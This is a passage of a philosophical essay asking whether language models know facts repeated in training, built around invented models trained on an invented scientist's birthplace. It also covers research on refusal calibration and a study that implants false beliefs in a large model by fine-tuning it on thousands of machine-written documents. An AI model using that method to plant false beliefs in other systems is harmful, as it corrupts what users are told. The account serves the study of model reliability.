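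Holguín (2022), in *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing*, lowers the standard for belief instead. On his view, to think that something is so is roughly to guess that it is the answer to the question at hand, and believing is probably the same as thinking. A student who writes "1603" because it seems the best answer would then believe it, however unsure she feels. The two versions of Model 10 would also have different beliefs. If Szeged has 37.5% and no other city has more than 25%, Szeged is the model's best guess, so the model believes the truth. If Budapest has 62.5%, the model believes that Fenwick was born in Budapest, even though it sometimes outputs "Szeged".

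This makes it easy for a model to have a belief. Model 0 also has a best guess about Fenwick, and if that guess happened to be Szeged, it would have a true belief even though it never met the fact in training. Only the other conditions in the definition could then rule that belief out as knowledge.

Exams also differ from tests of a model in a way that affects all these views. We can't return a student to exactly the same state and ask her eight times, because she would remember the earlier tries. If we could, she might write "1603" three times and other dates five times, and people might be less willing to say that she knew. We can't infer what they would say in that case from a survey about a single correct answer.

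### Whether a model can tell what it has learned

Radford's examinee can't tell that he learned the date. To test whether models can do better, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) asked a model whether an answer it had proposed was true, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They also trained models to predict whether they would get a question right before they proposed an answer. Large models did fairly well, particularly on multiple-choice questions. Later research generally found that models can judge with some accuracy whether they have the answer to a question.

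Knowing how much it has learned about something is harder for a model than judging a single answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on diary entries by invented people, each of whom had written between one and eight. They then asked for all of a person's entries in order and counted an answer as correct only if it had the right number of entries and no errors. Small models produced a seemingly random number of entries, leaving some out or inventing extra ones. Larger models more often gave the right number, and they did no worse on people with eight entries than on people with one.

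Prato and colleagues interpret this as the model understanding how much it knows. A less ambitious explanation is that a model produces "Tom's Diary Entry 4" only if training made that heading probable, and otherwise ends the list. Training included the full correct answers for 90% of the people, so the models had seen thousands of examples of where to stop. Still, to stop at the right point, a model must be affected differently by entries it trained on than by entries that never existed, which is part of what Radford's examinee lacks. The results don't show how much this depends on the number of times an entry appeared, because training continued until the models stopped improving and could have repeated each entry many times.

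The models also did better when all of a person's entries were in one document. Flan-T5 models came close to perfect accuracy in that case but did badly when the entries were in separate documents, even though the total text was the same.

Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to find units inside a language model that respond to names it can recall facts about, and others that respond to unfamiliar names. When they artificially activated the units for unfamiliar names, a chatbot became more likely to refuse questions about famous people. Activating the units for familiar names made it more likely to invent facts about people who didn't exist.

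In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model seems to decline factual questions about people by default, and units for familiar names suppress the refusal. When they asked it to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named one he did not write. His name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model apparently couldn't recall any of his papers.

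Familiarity with a name is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has learned a particular fact. If many passages mentioned Fenwick's work, Model 1 would easily recognise her name, and it might answer the question about her birthplace when it should have declined.

A model's confidence in an answer may not rise steadily with the number of times the fact appeared in training. In the invented example with "Budapest" and "Szeged", the model is almost certain of the wrong city when Fenwick's birthplace never appeared, and least confident when it appeared 50 times. This is an extreme case, but it shows why we can't simply use a model's confidence to infer how often the training text stated a fact.

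### Refusing to answer

Users rarely see a model's probabilities, only whether it answers or abstains, and a model that abstains more often isn't necessarily better at recognising what it can't recall. Suppose two models would each get 60 of 100 questions wrong if they had to answer them all, and each abstains on 40. The first abstains on 36 questions it would have got wrong and four it would have got right, which leaves 36 right answers and 24 wrong ones. The second abstains at random, so on average it skips 24 questions it would have got wrong and 16 it would have got right, which leaves 24 right answers and 36 wrong ones.

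Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, measure this difference with what they call the Refusal Index:

$$\text{RI} = \operatorname{corr}\big(\operatorname{rank}(r_i),\ \operatorname{rank}(w_i)\big)$$

Here $r_i$ is the probability that the model refuses question $i$, and $w_i$ is the probability that it would get the question wrong. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse a question that it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if refusals are unrelated to errors. The researchers estimated the index by letting a model refuse questions, then making it answer the ones it had refused, and fitting a statistical model to the four combinations of refused or answered and right or wrong.

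The study tested 16 models from 2024 and 2025. On questions drawn from Wikipedia, five open-weight models averaged 0.48 on an index of how well refusals track errors, which means theirs did so only partly. Telling models to be more cautious made them refuse more often but hardly changed the index: across four sets of instructions, the refusal rate typically varied by 39% of its average and the index by 9%. More accurate models weren't reliably better at refusing, since accuracy accounted for only about a quarter of the variation between models. The developer mattered more, and Anthropic's Claude models scored highest. Newer models may do better, but the results suggest that recalling more facts and recognising the limits of that recall are partly separate abilities.

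The models did worse when the researchers supplied documents that didn't settle the question. The average index was 0.32 when the documents left the answer out and 0.24 when they contradicted one another. A chatbot with a search tool may therefore answer more questions correctly but still be bad at recognising when its search has failed.

Whether Model 10 should answer depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. AA-Omniscience, a test that the company Artificial Analysis published in late 2025, adds a point for each right answer, subtracts a point for each wrong one and gives nothing for abstaining. With three right answers in eight, Model 10 would lose an average of a quarter of a point per question by answering, so it would do better to abstain. One of the scores that Pan and colleagues use for comparison gives a point for a right answer and subtracts 0.2 points for every attempt, right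 or wrong. On that score, the model would gain an average of 0.175 points per question by answering. Its confidence is the same in both cases, so a refusal can reflect how a developer weighs errors as well as what the model has retained.

### Knowing that one knows

Some philosophers hold that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. This is called the KK principle. By this principle, Radford's examinee would not count as knowing the dates he gave, because he thought he was only guessing. Language models would also not count as knowing a large share of what they can recall, if their refusals are a fair measure of how well they can identify what they can recall.

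The principle has some appeal, since someone who knows the way to the station but feels completely lost will ask for directions, and the knowledge does them little good. But it leads to a regress. Knowing where Fenwick was born would require knowing that one knows it, which would require knowing that one knows that one knows it, and so on. A defender can say that people have all this further knowledge implicitly, as they may implicitly believe that zebras don't wear overcoats. That is hard to accept of a small child who knows where her shoes are but has no concept of knowledge.

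*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that models have a kind of "animal knowledge", which requires a reliable source but no ability to reflect on it. Models lack access to the reasons why their information is well founded, so they can't justify it as a person can, and they reproduce errors in their training text as readily as truths. This is a serious limitation, but it concerns a more demanding kind of knowledge. Someone who remembers that Canberra is the capital of Australia has usually forgotten where they learned it, yet few people would conclude that they don't know it.

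Knowing a fact therefore doesn't require knowing that one knows it. Suppose Model 1,000 gave Fenwick's birthplace correctly under every wording, but said it was only guessing when asked whether it was sure. Users would then have a reason to check the answer, but a poor reason to deny that the model knew the birthplace, if models can know anything. If Model 10 accurately reported that it had a three in eight chance of being right, it would know something about its own reliability but still not know where Fenwick was born.

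## Whether a correct answer learned from repetition is justified

Model 1,000 correctly answers "Szeged" however someone words the question. Even if it also believes the answer, on the traditional definition it knows where Fenwick was born only if the belief is justified. A person could justify it by pointing to a birth certificate, or to a biographer who had seen one. Model 1,000 gives the answer because its training text stated it a thousand times, but a thousand websites can also repeat a mistake.

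### Five definitions of knowing

Not every definition of knowledge requires justification. Fierro and colleagues took five from the philosophical literature and worked out what each would demand of a language model:

- True belief, from Crispin Sartwell. The model must give the fact high confidence compared with the alternatives. It must also believe everything that follows from the fact and nothing that contradicts it.
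- Justified true belief. The standard for believing is lower, but there must be a rationale, such as sound written reasoning or a training passage that states the fact.
- Knowledge as a basic notion, from Timothy Williamson, who thinks we can't define knowledge in terms of belief and justification. The model must hold the fact in some kind of "knowledge bank".
- Intellectual virtue, from Linda Zagzebski. The belief must be true, and the model must have arrived at it by aiming at the truth.
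- Useful belief, from J. L. Austin. The belief must lead to correct predictions about relevant matters, at least most of the time.

Zagzebski's definition is meant to exclude luck. She imagines a judge who follows procedure perfectly and convicts a man on fabricated evidence. Someone has secretly swapped the accused with the real killer, so the judge sentences the right man by accident.

Fierro and colleagues tested some of the definitions on an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, using the fact that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals don't lay eggs. The last two answers together imply that platypuses aren't mammals, so the model failed the true-belief definition. It passed the justified version because it could explain step by step why platypuses count as mammals. It passed Austin's version because "mammals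 don't lay eggs" is nearly always right. Most people would probably also say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning it as a rule with exceptions, and we wouldn't conclude that they don't know a platypus is a mammal. Nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs, so this form of the true-belief definition may be too strict for people as well.

The researchers also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, and asked how far they agreed with each definition:

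| Definition | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Basic notion | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Useful belief | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

Only about 38 computer scientists responded, so each of their percentages has a margin of error of up to 16 points. Fierro and colleagues suspect that the word "useful" put some people off Austin's definition. The basic notion may also have scored low partly because Fierro and colleagues' version leaves out Williamson's condition that only truths can be known.

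Only 22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists denied that non-human entities can know things. Among the philosophers, 24% said that language models could in theory know something, as did 55% of the computer scientists. The share who said that current models do know something was 13 points lower among the philosophers and roughly 20 points lower among the computer scientists.

Justified true belief and intellectual virtue did best across the two groups. Both accounts of knowledge depend on how the model got its answer, so how often the fact appeared in training could matter.

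### How reliable the process is

Reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, holds that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, grant that this view could allow for knowledge in animals and machines. They argue that crediting language models with justified true belief is a category mistake, because models lack belief, justification and any means of evaluating truth. But they apply that argument only to the traditional definition of knowledge and don't examine reliabilism, so someone who thinks that models have beliefs can still ask how reliable the process behind them is.

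Reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, but the process behind any belief fits many descriptions, and it may be reliable under one and unreliable under another. Epistemologists call this the generality problem, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed it against reliabilism in 1998. OLMo-2-1B, one of the models that Gottesman and colleagues tested, got few of the PopQA questions right overall, but most of those whose subject and answer often appeared together in its training data. When it gives a right answer about a well-known person, the process is unreliable if described as answering PopQA questions, but reliable if described as answering questions about facts that appeared this often in its training data.

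If the process is answering birthplace questions in general, the four models are equally reliable, because they differ only in their training passages about Fenwick's birthplace. Model 0's lucky guess is then exactly as justified as Model 1,000's answer. The justification would also depend on what users ask, since a model gets more right when people ask mostly about celebrities. Defining the process very narrowly, as answering this one question about Fenwick, is no better. A model that always outputs its most probable name is then either always right or always wrong, so every correct answer counts as justified, including a guess.

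Describing the process by how often the fact occurred in training gives more sensible results. With no occurrences, a guess at a Hungarian city is usually wrong. One occurrence early in training seems to improve the odds very little. After ten occurrences, a model that is right three times in eight still fails the test, because being mostly right requires being right more than half the time. After a thousand, the models in the experiments did well on most tests.

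A reliabilist who defines the process by how often a fact appeared in training needs a reason besides getting the results we want. They could say that guessing from the name "Orsolya" and recalling a passage are different computations, and that the count affects which one decides the answer. The count is then only a rough guide to the computation, because two facts that each appeared ten times can leave traces of very different strength.

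Measuring reliability only on "facts seen this often" excludes frequently repeated falsehoods, because a fact is true by definition. Training doesn't exclude them. A fairer description of Model 1,000's process is "repeating what the text has stated a thousand times", and its reliability depends on how many of those statements are true.

### Whether the answer would change with the fact

Fenwick's birthplace influences a model's answer in two steps. People wrote passages based on what they knew or believed about where she was born, and training adjusted the model's weights based on those passages. The experiments with invented facts measure only the second step, because the invented passages don't describe anything real.

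Robert Nozick proposed a condition, sensitivity, that covers the whole route from the fact to the belief. A belief is sensitive when the subject would not hold it if it were false. Fierro and colleagues cite Nozick for justified true belief, but he is better known for replacing justification with sensitivity. To apply the condition to Fenwick, we suppose that she was born in Pécs instead, change as little else as possible, and ask what each model would then answer.

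Model 0 would still answer "Szeged" if it guesses from her first name, so its answer isn't sensitive. Neither is Model 1's if its single passage left no usable trace. If the passage did leave one, the answer's sensitivity depends on whether the passage's writer would have written "Pécs". The writer who confused Fenwick with a colleague from Szeged would have written "Szeged" anyway. Model 10 may follow its passages on some tries and guess on others. Model 1,000 would follow its passages almost without fail, so its answer is sensitive if those passages go back to someone who had checked, and insensitive if they are a thousand copies of the confused writer's profile. More occurrences make a model follow the text more reliably, without making the text any more sensitive to the fact.

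The first link is a question for historians, but researchers can test the second by training another model on the same passages with "Pécs" in place of "Szeged".

Many philosophers think sensitivity is too strict a requirement for knowledge. Ernest Sosa imagines dropping a rubbish bag down the chute in a tall building. He surely knows it will soon be in the basement. Yet if it had snagged on the way down, he would still believe it was about to arrive.

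### Pritchard's unsafe source

A popular alternative is safety, on which a belief counts as knowledge only if the believer could not easily have been wrong when forming it in the same way. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, uses this condition to argue that nobody can gain knowledge simply by trusting a chatbot. He accepts that chatbots are reliable in the sense that their answers are very likely to be right. But something can succeed nearly every time and still come close to failing each time. For example, a parachute with a design flaw might open on 99% of jumps but almost fail to open on each of them.

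He illustrates knowledge with a lottery ticket. Someone who concludes from the long odds that the ticket has lost is very probably right but doesn't know that it lost, since the belief would have been false if a few balls had fallen differently. Someone who reads the result in a respected newspaper does know, because such newspapers take great care to print the right numbers.

Pritchard thinks chatbots fail this test because they invent facts and sources, and usually withdraw them as soon as a user objects. He concludes that chatbots are indifferent to truth. Training has made them imitate expert answers, which are mostly true. But chatbots also produce falsehoods easily and in surprising ways. A user who checks a chatbot's answer elsewhere can still come to know it.

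This argument concerns the user's belief, since Pritchard denies that chatbots have beliefs, but the same test applies to the four models' answers. Model 0's guess is unsafe because guessing the same way gives the wrong city for most Hungarians. Model 1's answer is hardly safer if its one passage left only a faint trace. Model 10 is right on three tries in eight, so its next answer would probably be wrong. But suppose Model 1,000 gives "Szeged" a probability of 99.9% under every wording, and would have done much the same without several hundred of its passages. If the passages are trustworthy, it is hard to see how its answer could easily have been wrong.

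Pritchard's newspaper example supports the same conclusion. He trusts the newspaper about the lottery because newspapers are careful with lottery results. Even if the same paper were careless with celebrity gossip, its readers could still know the winning numbers. A chatbot could likewise be a safe source for very frequent facts and an unsafe one for rare facts. Pritchard might reply that the newspaper's staff care about accuracy and a chatbot doesn't, but safety, as he defines it, depends on how easily an error could occur, not on whether anyone cares about accuracy. He himself compares chatbots to thermometers, and a good thermometer is a safe source for the temperature even though it doesn't care about truth.

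His conclusion fits many users better than it fits Model 1,000. Someone who asks a chatbot about Fenwick can't see how many training passages gave her birthplace. If they believe whatever it outputs, their method leads them to accept its inventions as well as its best answers. A user who asks only about topics any encyclopedia would cover is in a stronger position.

An answer is harder to count as safe when the chatbot draws it at random. If the chatbot draws answers in proportion to their probability, Model 1,000 gives a wrong city about once in a thousand tries, and only a different random number separates that error from the right answer. Similarly, the odds against a winning lottery ticket are far longer than a thousand to one, yet Pritchard still calls the holder's belief that the ticket is a loser unsafe. By that standard, the drawn answer is unsafe even for a fact with a thousand occurrences,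 while the same weights give a safe answer when the software always picks the most probable name. Developers can also exclude very improbable tokens from the draw, which would remove the problem for this question. It would be strange if knowing where Fenwick was born depended on such a setting, which could be a reason to read "easily" less strictly than Pritchard does.

### Several copies of the morning paper

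In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a man who buys several copies of the same morning paper to assure himself that what it says is true. The extra copies are useless because any error in the first will be in all of them.

We can put numbers on this. Suppose a source is four times as likely to state that Fenwick was born in Szeged if this is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds:

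$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{evidence})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{evidence})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{false})}$$

If the odds that a claim is true start out even, one source raises them to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A second, independent source multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, or 94%, and ten independent sources raise them to about a million to one. A copy of the first source would repeat the claim whether or not it was true, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 even after a thousand copies.

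A copy is still some evidence for a claim if the person copying is more likely to repeat true claims than false ones. Suppose an editor would reprint the claim 60% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false, perhaps because she sometimes telephones Fenwick to check. Her copy then doubles the odds that the claim is true, from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1.

Training does not distinguish independent sources from copies. Suppose that Fenwick was born in either Szeged or Vienna, and that each original source is four times as likely to name the right city as the wrong one. Ten people independently research it and write "Szeged". One person writes "Vienna", and 299 websites copy the mistake. The evidence favours Szeged by $4^{10}/4$, or 262,144 to 1, but in a simple memory that adds one for each occurrence, "Vienna" scores 300 and "Szeged" scores 10.

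Exact repetition has a little less effect in real training, since Chang and colleagues found that gains from exact repeats generally fade faster than gains from rewordings, and developers often delete duplicate documents beforehand. Neither helps if 299 websites rewrite the mistaken profile in their own words. Those copies would survive the deletion and give the model the varied wording it learns best from, even though they all came from one source.

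Asking a chatbot the same question eight times is like buying more copies of a newspaper to check its story. Eight answers of "Szeged" are good evidence that the model's weights favour Szeged, but they are very little better than one answer as evidence of where Fenwick was born.

### Frequent falsehoods

Training might still favour truths in some other way, for instance because errors are less predictable. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this with small models and 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. After training, he compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of every wrong solution that his method could have generated:

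$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{wrong}_i)}$$

A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. Summing over the wrong answers matters because the usual test, which compares the correct answer with a single wrong one, exaggerates any preference. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and splits the rest evenly among ten wrong answers seems to favor the correct one by ten to one, though it is as likely to be wrong as right. Krestnikov withdrew a claim from an earlier version of the study after finding that the claim rested on this effect.

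When the errors were random, the correct solution's share was 59% in a model with 86 million weights, and smaller models showed no preference for it. In the main experiments where one false rule produced all the errors for a given type of problem, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every model size. It fell below 50% mostly because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. A different false rule left the correct solution somewhat ahead, at 55.6% in the largest of these models, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this.

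So training in these models gave truth a modest advantage over scattered errors and usually none over a consistent falsehood. The truth about Fenwick's birthplace might not get even that modest advantage, because a model can learn the rules of addition from other sums, but no rule gives her birthplace. If 299 websites copy "Vienna", the error is consistent. The models were also tiny by current standards, and a larger model has learned more related facts that could conflict with a false claim.

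*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines how firmly a much larger model holds a falsehood it has learned from repetition. For each of 24 false claims, the researchers had a language model write 40,000 documents that assumed the claim was true. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F (350 °F is usual). They then fine-tuned the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 separately on each set of documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

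Fine-tuned models usually began to favour the false claim after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and more documents helped with the least plausible claims. The models also used the claims in other tasks. For example, one that had learned the wrong baking temperature would use it in code for a smart oven. For direct questions, 40,000 paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as 40,000 varied documents, but varied documents worked much better when the model had to apply the claim to something else. Rewording a single source many times was therefore enough to make the model answer questions wrongly.

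The models mostly kept the more plausible beliefs when challenged. Slocum and colleagues told them that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles, but this made only a slight difference. Most of the claims also survived four rounds of argument with another model that pointed out contradictions, as well as longer written reasoning in a second model, Qwen3. Claims that conflicted with basic science were more fragile. A model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

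Models hold less firmly to a falsehood given in the prompt, and Slocum and colleagues found that they often abandoned such claims in the debate. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports an attempt to strengthen the effect of prompting by fine-tuning models on documents that matched facts supplied in the prompt. This worked better than prompting alone, but the models still gave in to push-back more readily than models fine-tuned on the falsehood itself.

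Pritchard took a chatbot's readiness to retract as a sign of indifference to truth. These fine-tuned models defended false claims without retracting them, so firmness is no better as a sign of care for the truth. Internal evidence doesn't help much either. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements classed most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. In a stricter test on a smaller model, probes separated most implanted falsehoods from truths but missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events too recent to appear in the model's original training text.

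In most of these experiments, the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on one claim at a time and added no documents supporting the truth. In pretraining, a false claim competes with all the other text, so the figure of 2,000 documents doesn't apply there. The experiments do show that a model can hold a false claim in much the same way as a true one, if the text repeats it enough.

### Sources that disagree

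A careful reader gives more weight to a good source than to a bad one, and training a model to predict text gives it some incentive to do something similar. If a page with one falsehood is likely to contain more, a model that tracks how trustworthy the page seems will predict the rest of it better. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) found some support for that premise in news articles whose events annotators had labelled as certainly true or certainly false. About 2% of the event mentions were certainly false, and two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record how an article presents an event. An article that correctly reports that a meeting never took place would contain a "false" event but no error, so the result is only indirect evidence that errors cluster.

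Evidence is mixed on whether models learn more from sources that look trustworthy. Slocum and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggesting that training can teach models to do so. But when Slocum and colleagues rewrote their false documents to cite real and respected institutions, invented ones, or none, the models learned the claims equally well. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests, but it changed more than how authoritative the source seemed.

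Models are more sensitive to sources in the prompt than to sources in their training data. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that when documents in a prompt conflict, models consistently favour the ones with more credible sources. It also proposes a fine-tuning method that teaches models to ignore repetition, which suggests that they don't already do so. Choosing between two named sources in a prompt is much easier than giving them different weight during training, when the passages may be billions of tokens apart.

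If the training text contains two answers, a model may not learn the less common one in a form it can use. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, collected 1,094 questions on which obscure web pages disagree and found authoritative support for both answers to each. Some sources give Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910, for example, and others as 27 August. The researchers asked 32 models the questions without giving them access to the documents. The best, Kimi K3, gave both answers to 52.4% of the questions, one of them to 45.3%, and neither, or something incorrect, to 2.4%. For 206 questions, no model gave both.

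The researchers didn't have the models' training text, so they counted the documents for each answer in a public collection of web pages. The models failed altogether less often when the more common answer had more documents, and they gave both answers more often when the less common answer had more. These are associations in a substitute collection, so they can't show that the extra documents caused the differences.

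Giving both dates isn't the same as knowing when Mother Teresa was born, because at most one of them is right. But a person who has read that sources disagree should be less confident in either date, and a model that outputs only the majority answer doesn't tell its user about the disagreement. The majority may also be a result of sources copying one another. If Model 1,000 had also trained on five passages that name Pécs, it might still answer "Szeged" every time, with no sign of those passages in its answers to ordinary questions.

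### People who have forgotten their sources

People forget where they learned most of what they know, so it may seem unfair to hold any of this against a model. *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs* (Frise 2018) discusses an example from Goldman. Ichabod formed a belief years ago on excellent evidence. He has since forgotten all the evidence and come across nothing new for or against the belief, but he still holds it firmly. Goldman thinks the belief is still justified. If it isn't, hardly anyone is justified in believing much about history or geography.

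A common explanation is that memory preserves a belief's justification. This can show that Model 1,000's answer is justified only if there was a justification to preserve. Ichabod weighed good evidence when he formed his belief, whereas the training algorithm adjusted the weights to make whatever token came next more probable, and would have done the same for "Vienna" if the passage had named Vienna.

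Other supposed differences between people and models are smaller than they look. As Frise describes the psychology, human memory keeps the gist of what comes in, merges it with what is already there, and rebuilds the content at recall under the influence of the question. On this account, Ichabod largely rebuilds his belief when asked, much as a model puts its answer together afresh each time. Repetition also sways people. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino reported in 1977 that people rate statements as more likely to be true after meeting them several times.

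People have some ability to infer where a memory came from, which psychologists call source monitoring. People use clues such as the amount of detail to distinguish what they experienced from what they only imagined. But this wouldn't help Ichabod if he later learned that a certain almanac was full of errors, because he could no longer tell whether his belief came from it. Model 1,000 would have the same problem if the newspaper that first profiled Fenwick printed a retraction.

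The model is more like a small child than like Ichabod. The child believes what her parents tell her about where she was born and has never weighed their evidence, yet many philosophers would say that she knows it. If so, her belief counts as knowledge because it came from her parents, who were there and have no reason to mislead her. Whether Model 1,000's answer counts as knowledge would likewise depend on the people who wrote the thousand passages, and especially on whether several of them asked Fenwick or all of them copied someone who guessed.

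## Whether knowing is all or nothing

Most epistemologists think that someone either knows a fact or doesn't, a view called absolutism. They would object to saying that Model 10 partly knows where Fenwick was born and that Model 1,000 knows it better, just as they would if the same were said of two people. The opposing view, gradualism, holds that knowledge of a single fact comes in degrees.

### The case for absolutism

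In *The Pragmatic Dimension of Knowledge* (2009, first published in 1981), Dretske argues that if two people both know that today is Friday, neither can know it better than the other. More evidence might make one of them more certain, but that person wouldn't know it any better, just as water can boil at a higher temperature without boiling any better. Dretske accepts that knowledge of people, places and subjects has degrees, so one person can know a city better than another.

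*Know-How and Gradability* (Pavese, 2017) quotes a similar argument that Gilbert Ryle made in 1949. A boy can have partial knowledge of the counties of England if he knows some of them and not others, but he can't have incomplete knowledge that Sussex is an English county, because he either knows this or doesn't.

Jason Stanley added evidence from grammar in 2005. People can regret something very much, or regret it more than someone else does, but "I know that he left more than you do" and "Hannah knows better than Frank that she is poor" both sound wrong. People do say "she knows very well that he left", but Stanley thought that "very well" only adds emphasis there, like "very much" in "2 is very much an even number".

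Dutant (2007), in *The Limited Gradability of "knows"*, collected sentences that don't fit this explanation. One newspaper wrote that a baseball player "knows even better than" another that durability matters for a pitcher, evidently meaning that both players knew it and one knew it better. Dutant still agrees with Stanley that knowledge itself has no degrees. He compares "know" to "written". A thesis is written only once it is complete, so one finished thesis can't be more written than another, but it can be better written. In "well written", "well" measures the quality of the writing. Dutant suggests that in "knows well" it measures how much evidence someone has for a fact they know outright.

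On this account, a model could know Fenwick's birthplace better from passages by ten people who had each researched it than from passages by one person. A thousand copies of a single profile could not improve its knowledge in this way, because the copies add almost no evidence.

McGinn, in *Degrees of Knowledge*, points out that English has many words for degrees of belief, such as "suspect", "surmise" and "convinced", and none for degrees of knowledge. He concludes that knowledge can't be a kind of belief, contrary to the traditional definition. But something without degrees can depend on something that has them. Being old enough to vote, for example, has no degrees, even though it depends only on age, which does. Knowledge could similarly be belief that has passed some threshold of justification.

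An informal survey, *Graded Propositional Knowledge*, asked 60 people to rate how acceptable five English sentences were, from 0 to 10. Two of the sentences compared people's knowledge of easy facts, for example "Sean knows that Obama is President better than Meredith does". The other three concerned facts that take effort to grasp, such as that every integer greater than 1 is the product of primes. The sentences about easy facts averaged 5.28 and 4.93, and those about harder facts averaged between 6.93 and 7.35. All the differences between the two groups were statistically significant.

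The survey explains this by comparing knowing to drawing. People can draw better or worse, but "Joan draws squiggles better than Nathan does" also sounds odd, because drawing squiggles takes no skill. Philosophers may likewise have found graded knowledge strange because they chose facts that take no effort to learn. Fenwick's birthplace is such a fact, so the survey offers little support for saying that Model 1,000 knows it better. Five sentences are also a small sample, and people may have read "knows better" as "understands better". Dutant could accept all the ratings, because he already grants that such sentences make sense.

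### Partly knowing how, and partly knowing where

In English we can say "Carla knows in part how to fix the sink", but not "the teacher knows in part that her students cheated". Ryle used this difference to argue that knowing how to do something has degrees and knowing a fact doesn't, so knowing how can't be a matter of knowing facts.

Pavese rejects the argument, because degrees of knowing how may come entirely from facts that a person either knows or doesn't. Carla might know that she has to turn off the water and unscrew the trap, but not which washer to fit. She either knows each of these facts or doesn't, but she can know some without knowing the others. If two students have each found one way to solve a problem, one can know better how to solve it because her method is more elegant.

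Pavese notes that people can also partly know where to find good groceries, and the same explanation applies to knowing a birthplace. Suppose a model always answers "Hungary" when asked for Fenwick's country of birth and "the south" when asked which part, but gives a different city on each try. We could say that it partly knows where she was born, meaning that it knows two facts completely and a third not at all. Saying that a model partly knows something therefore doesn't have to conflict with absolutism.

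This doesn't cover Model 10, which gives the complete answer on some tries and a wrong one on others. In *Gradable know-how*, the philosopher Zhang objects that Pavese's account of knowing how leaves out a similar variation. Two people can know the same method equally well and differ in how reliably they succeed with it. If we treat recall as a skill that models can have more or less reliably, Model 10 and Model 1,000 differ in that skill. An absolutist about knowing facts can accept that, since Dretske never denied that skills have degrees.

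### Degrees above a threshold, or no threshold

Hetherington (2005), in *Knowing (How It Is) That P*, argues that knowledge of facts has degrees. Most people know that they have two hands, but a surgeon knows much more about how it is that she has them, including how the tendons and veins are arranged. Hetherington claims that someone knows a fact if and only if they know something about how it is so. Knowing a fact is therefore the same as having some amount of this further knowledge. Since the amount varies, so does how well someone knows the fact, and the surgeon knows that she has two hands better than most people know that they do.

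The last step is doubtful. Someone is a parent if and only if they have at least one child, but a mother of five is not more of a parent than a mother of one. An absolutist can likewise say that the surgeon knows more facts about hands, but does not know any better than anyone else that she has two hands. A model that could also name the hospital where Fenwick was born would know one more fact about her.

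Pallagrosi argues in *Knowledge Comes in Degrees* that knowledge must come in degrees because justification, which is part of knowledge, does. Lai (2023) also thinks knowledge comes in degrees, but replies in *Epistemic Gradualism's Argument from Components* that this conclusion doesn't follow. A graded ingredient can produce an all-or-nothing result if there is a cut-off, as with age and the right to vote.

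Hetherington's degrees all lie within knowledge, so he and the absolutists can both accept a threshold that separates knowing from not knowing. Lai (2021), in *Epistemic Gradualism Versus Epistemic Absolutism*, therefore thinks the two sides have been arguing about the wrong thing, and asks whether that threshold exists. Kavaz (2023), in *Degrees of Knowledge*, a master's thesis that defends gradualism, illustrates the choice with obesity and the colour red. Doctors define obesity by a cut-off in weight relative to height, and someone just below it isn't obese. Some shades are clearly red and others clearly aren't, but the colours between them change gradually, with no cut-off, and Lai thinks the same is true of knowledge.

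Lai's version of the dispute matters more for the four models than Hetherington's. Hetherington's degrees would rank models that already know where Fenwick was born, but in the hard cases, such as Model 10, we have to ask whether the model knows this at all.

### One more occurrence

Imagine a series of 1,001 models with the same design, trained on every number of passages about Fenwick's birthplace from 0 to 1,000. Suppose that models can know facts, that the model with no passages doesn't know where she was born, and that the model with a thousand does. A single extra passage seems too small a change to turn ignorance into knowledge. That gives the following argument:

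1. A model with 0 occurrences doesn't know the fact.
2. For any number $n$, if a model with $n$ occurrences doesn't know the fact, a model with $n+1$ doesn't know it either.
3. Therefore, a model with 1,000 occurrences doesn't know the fact.

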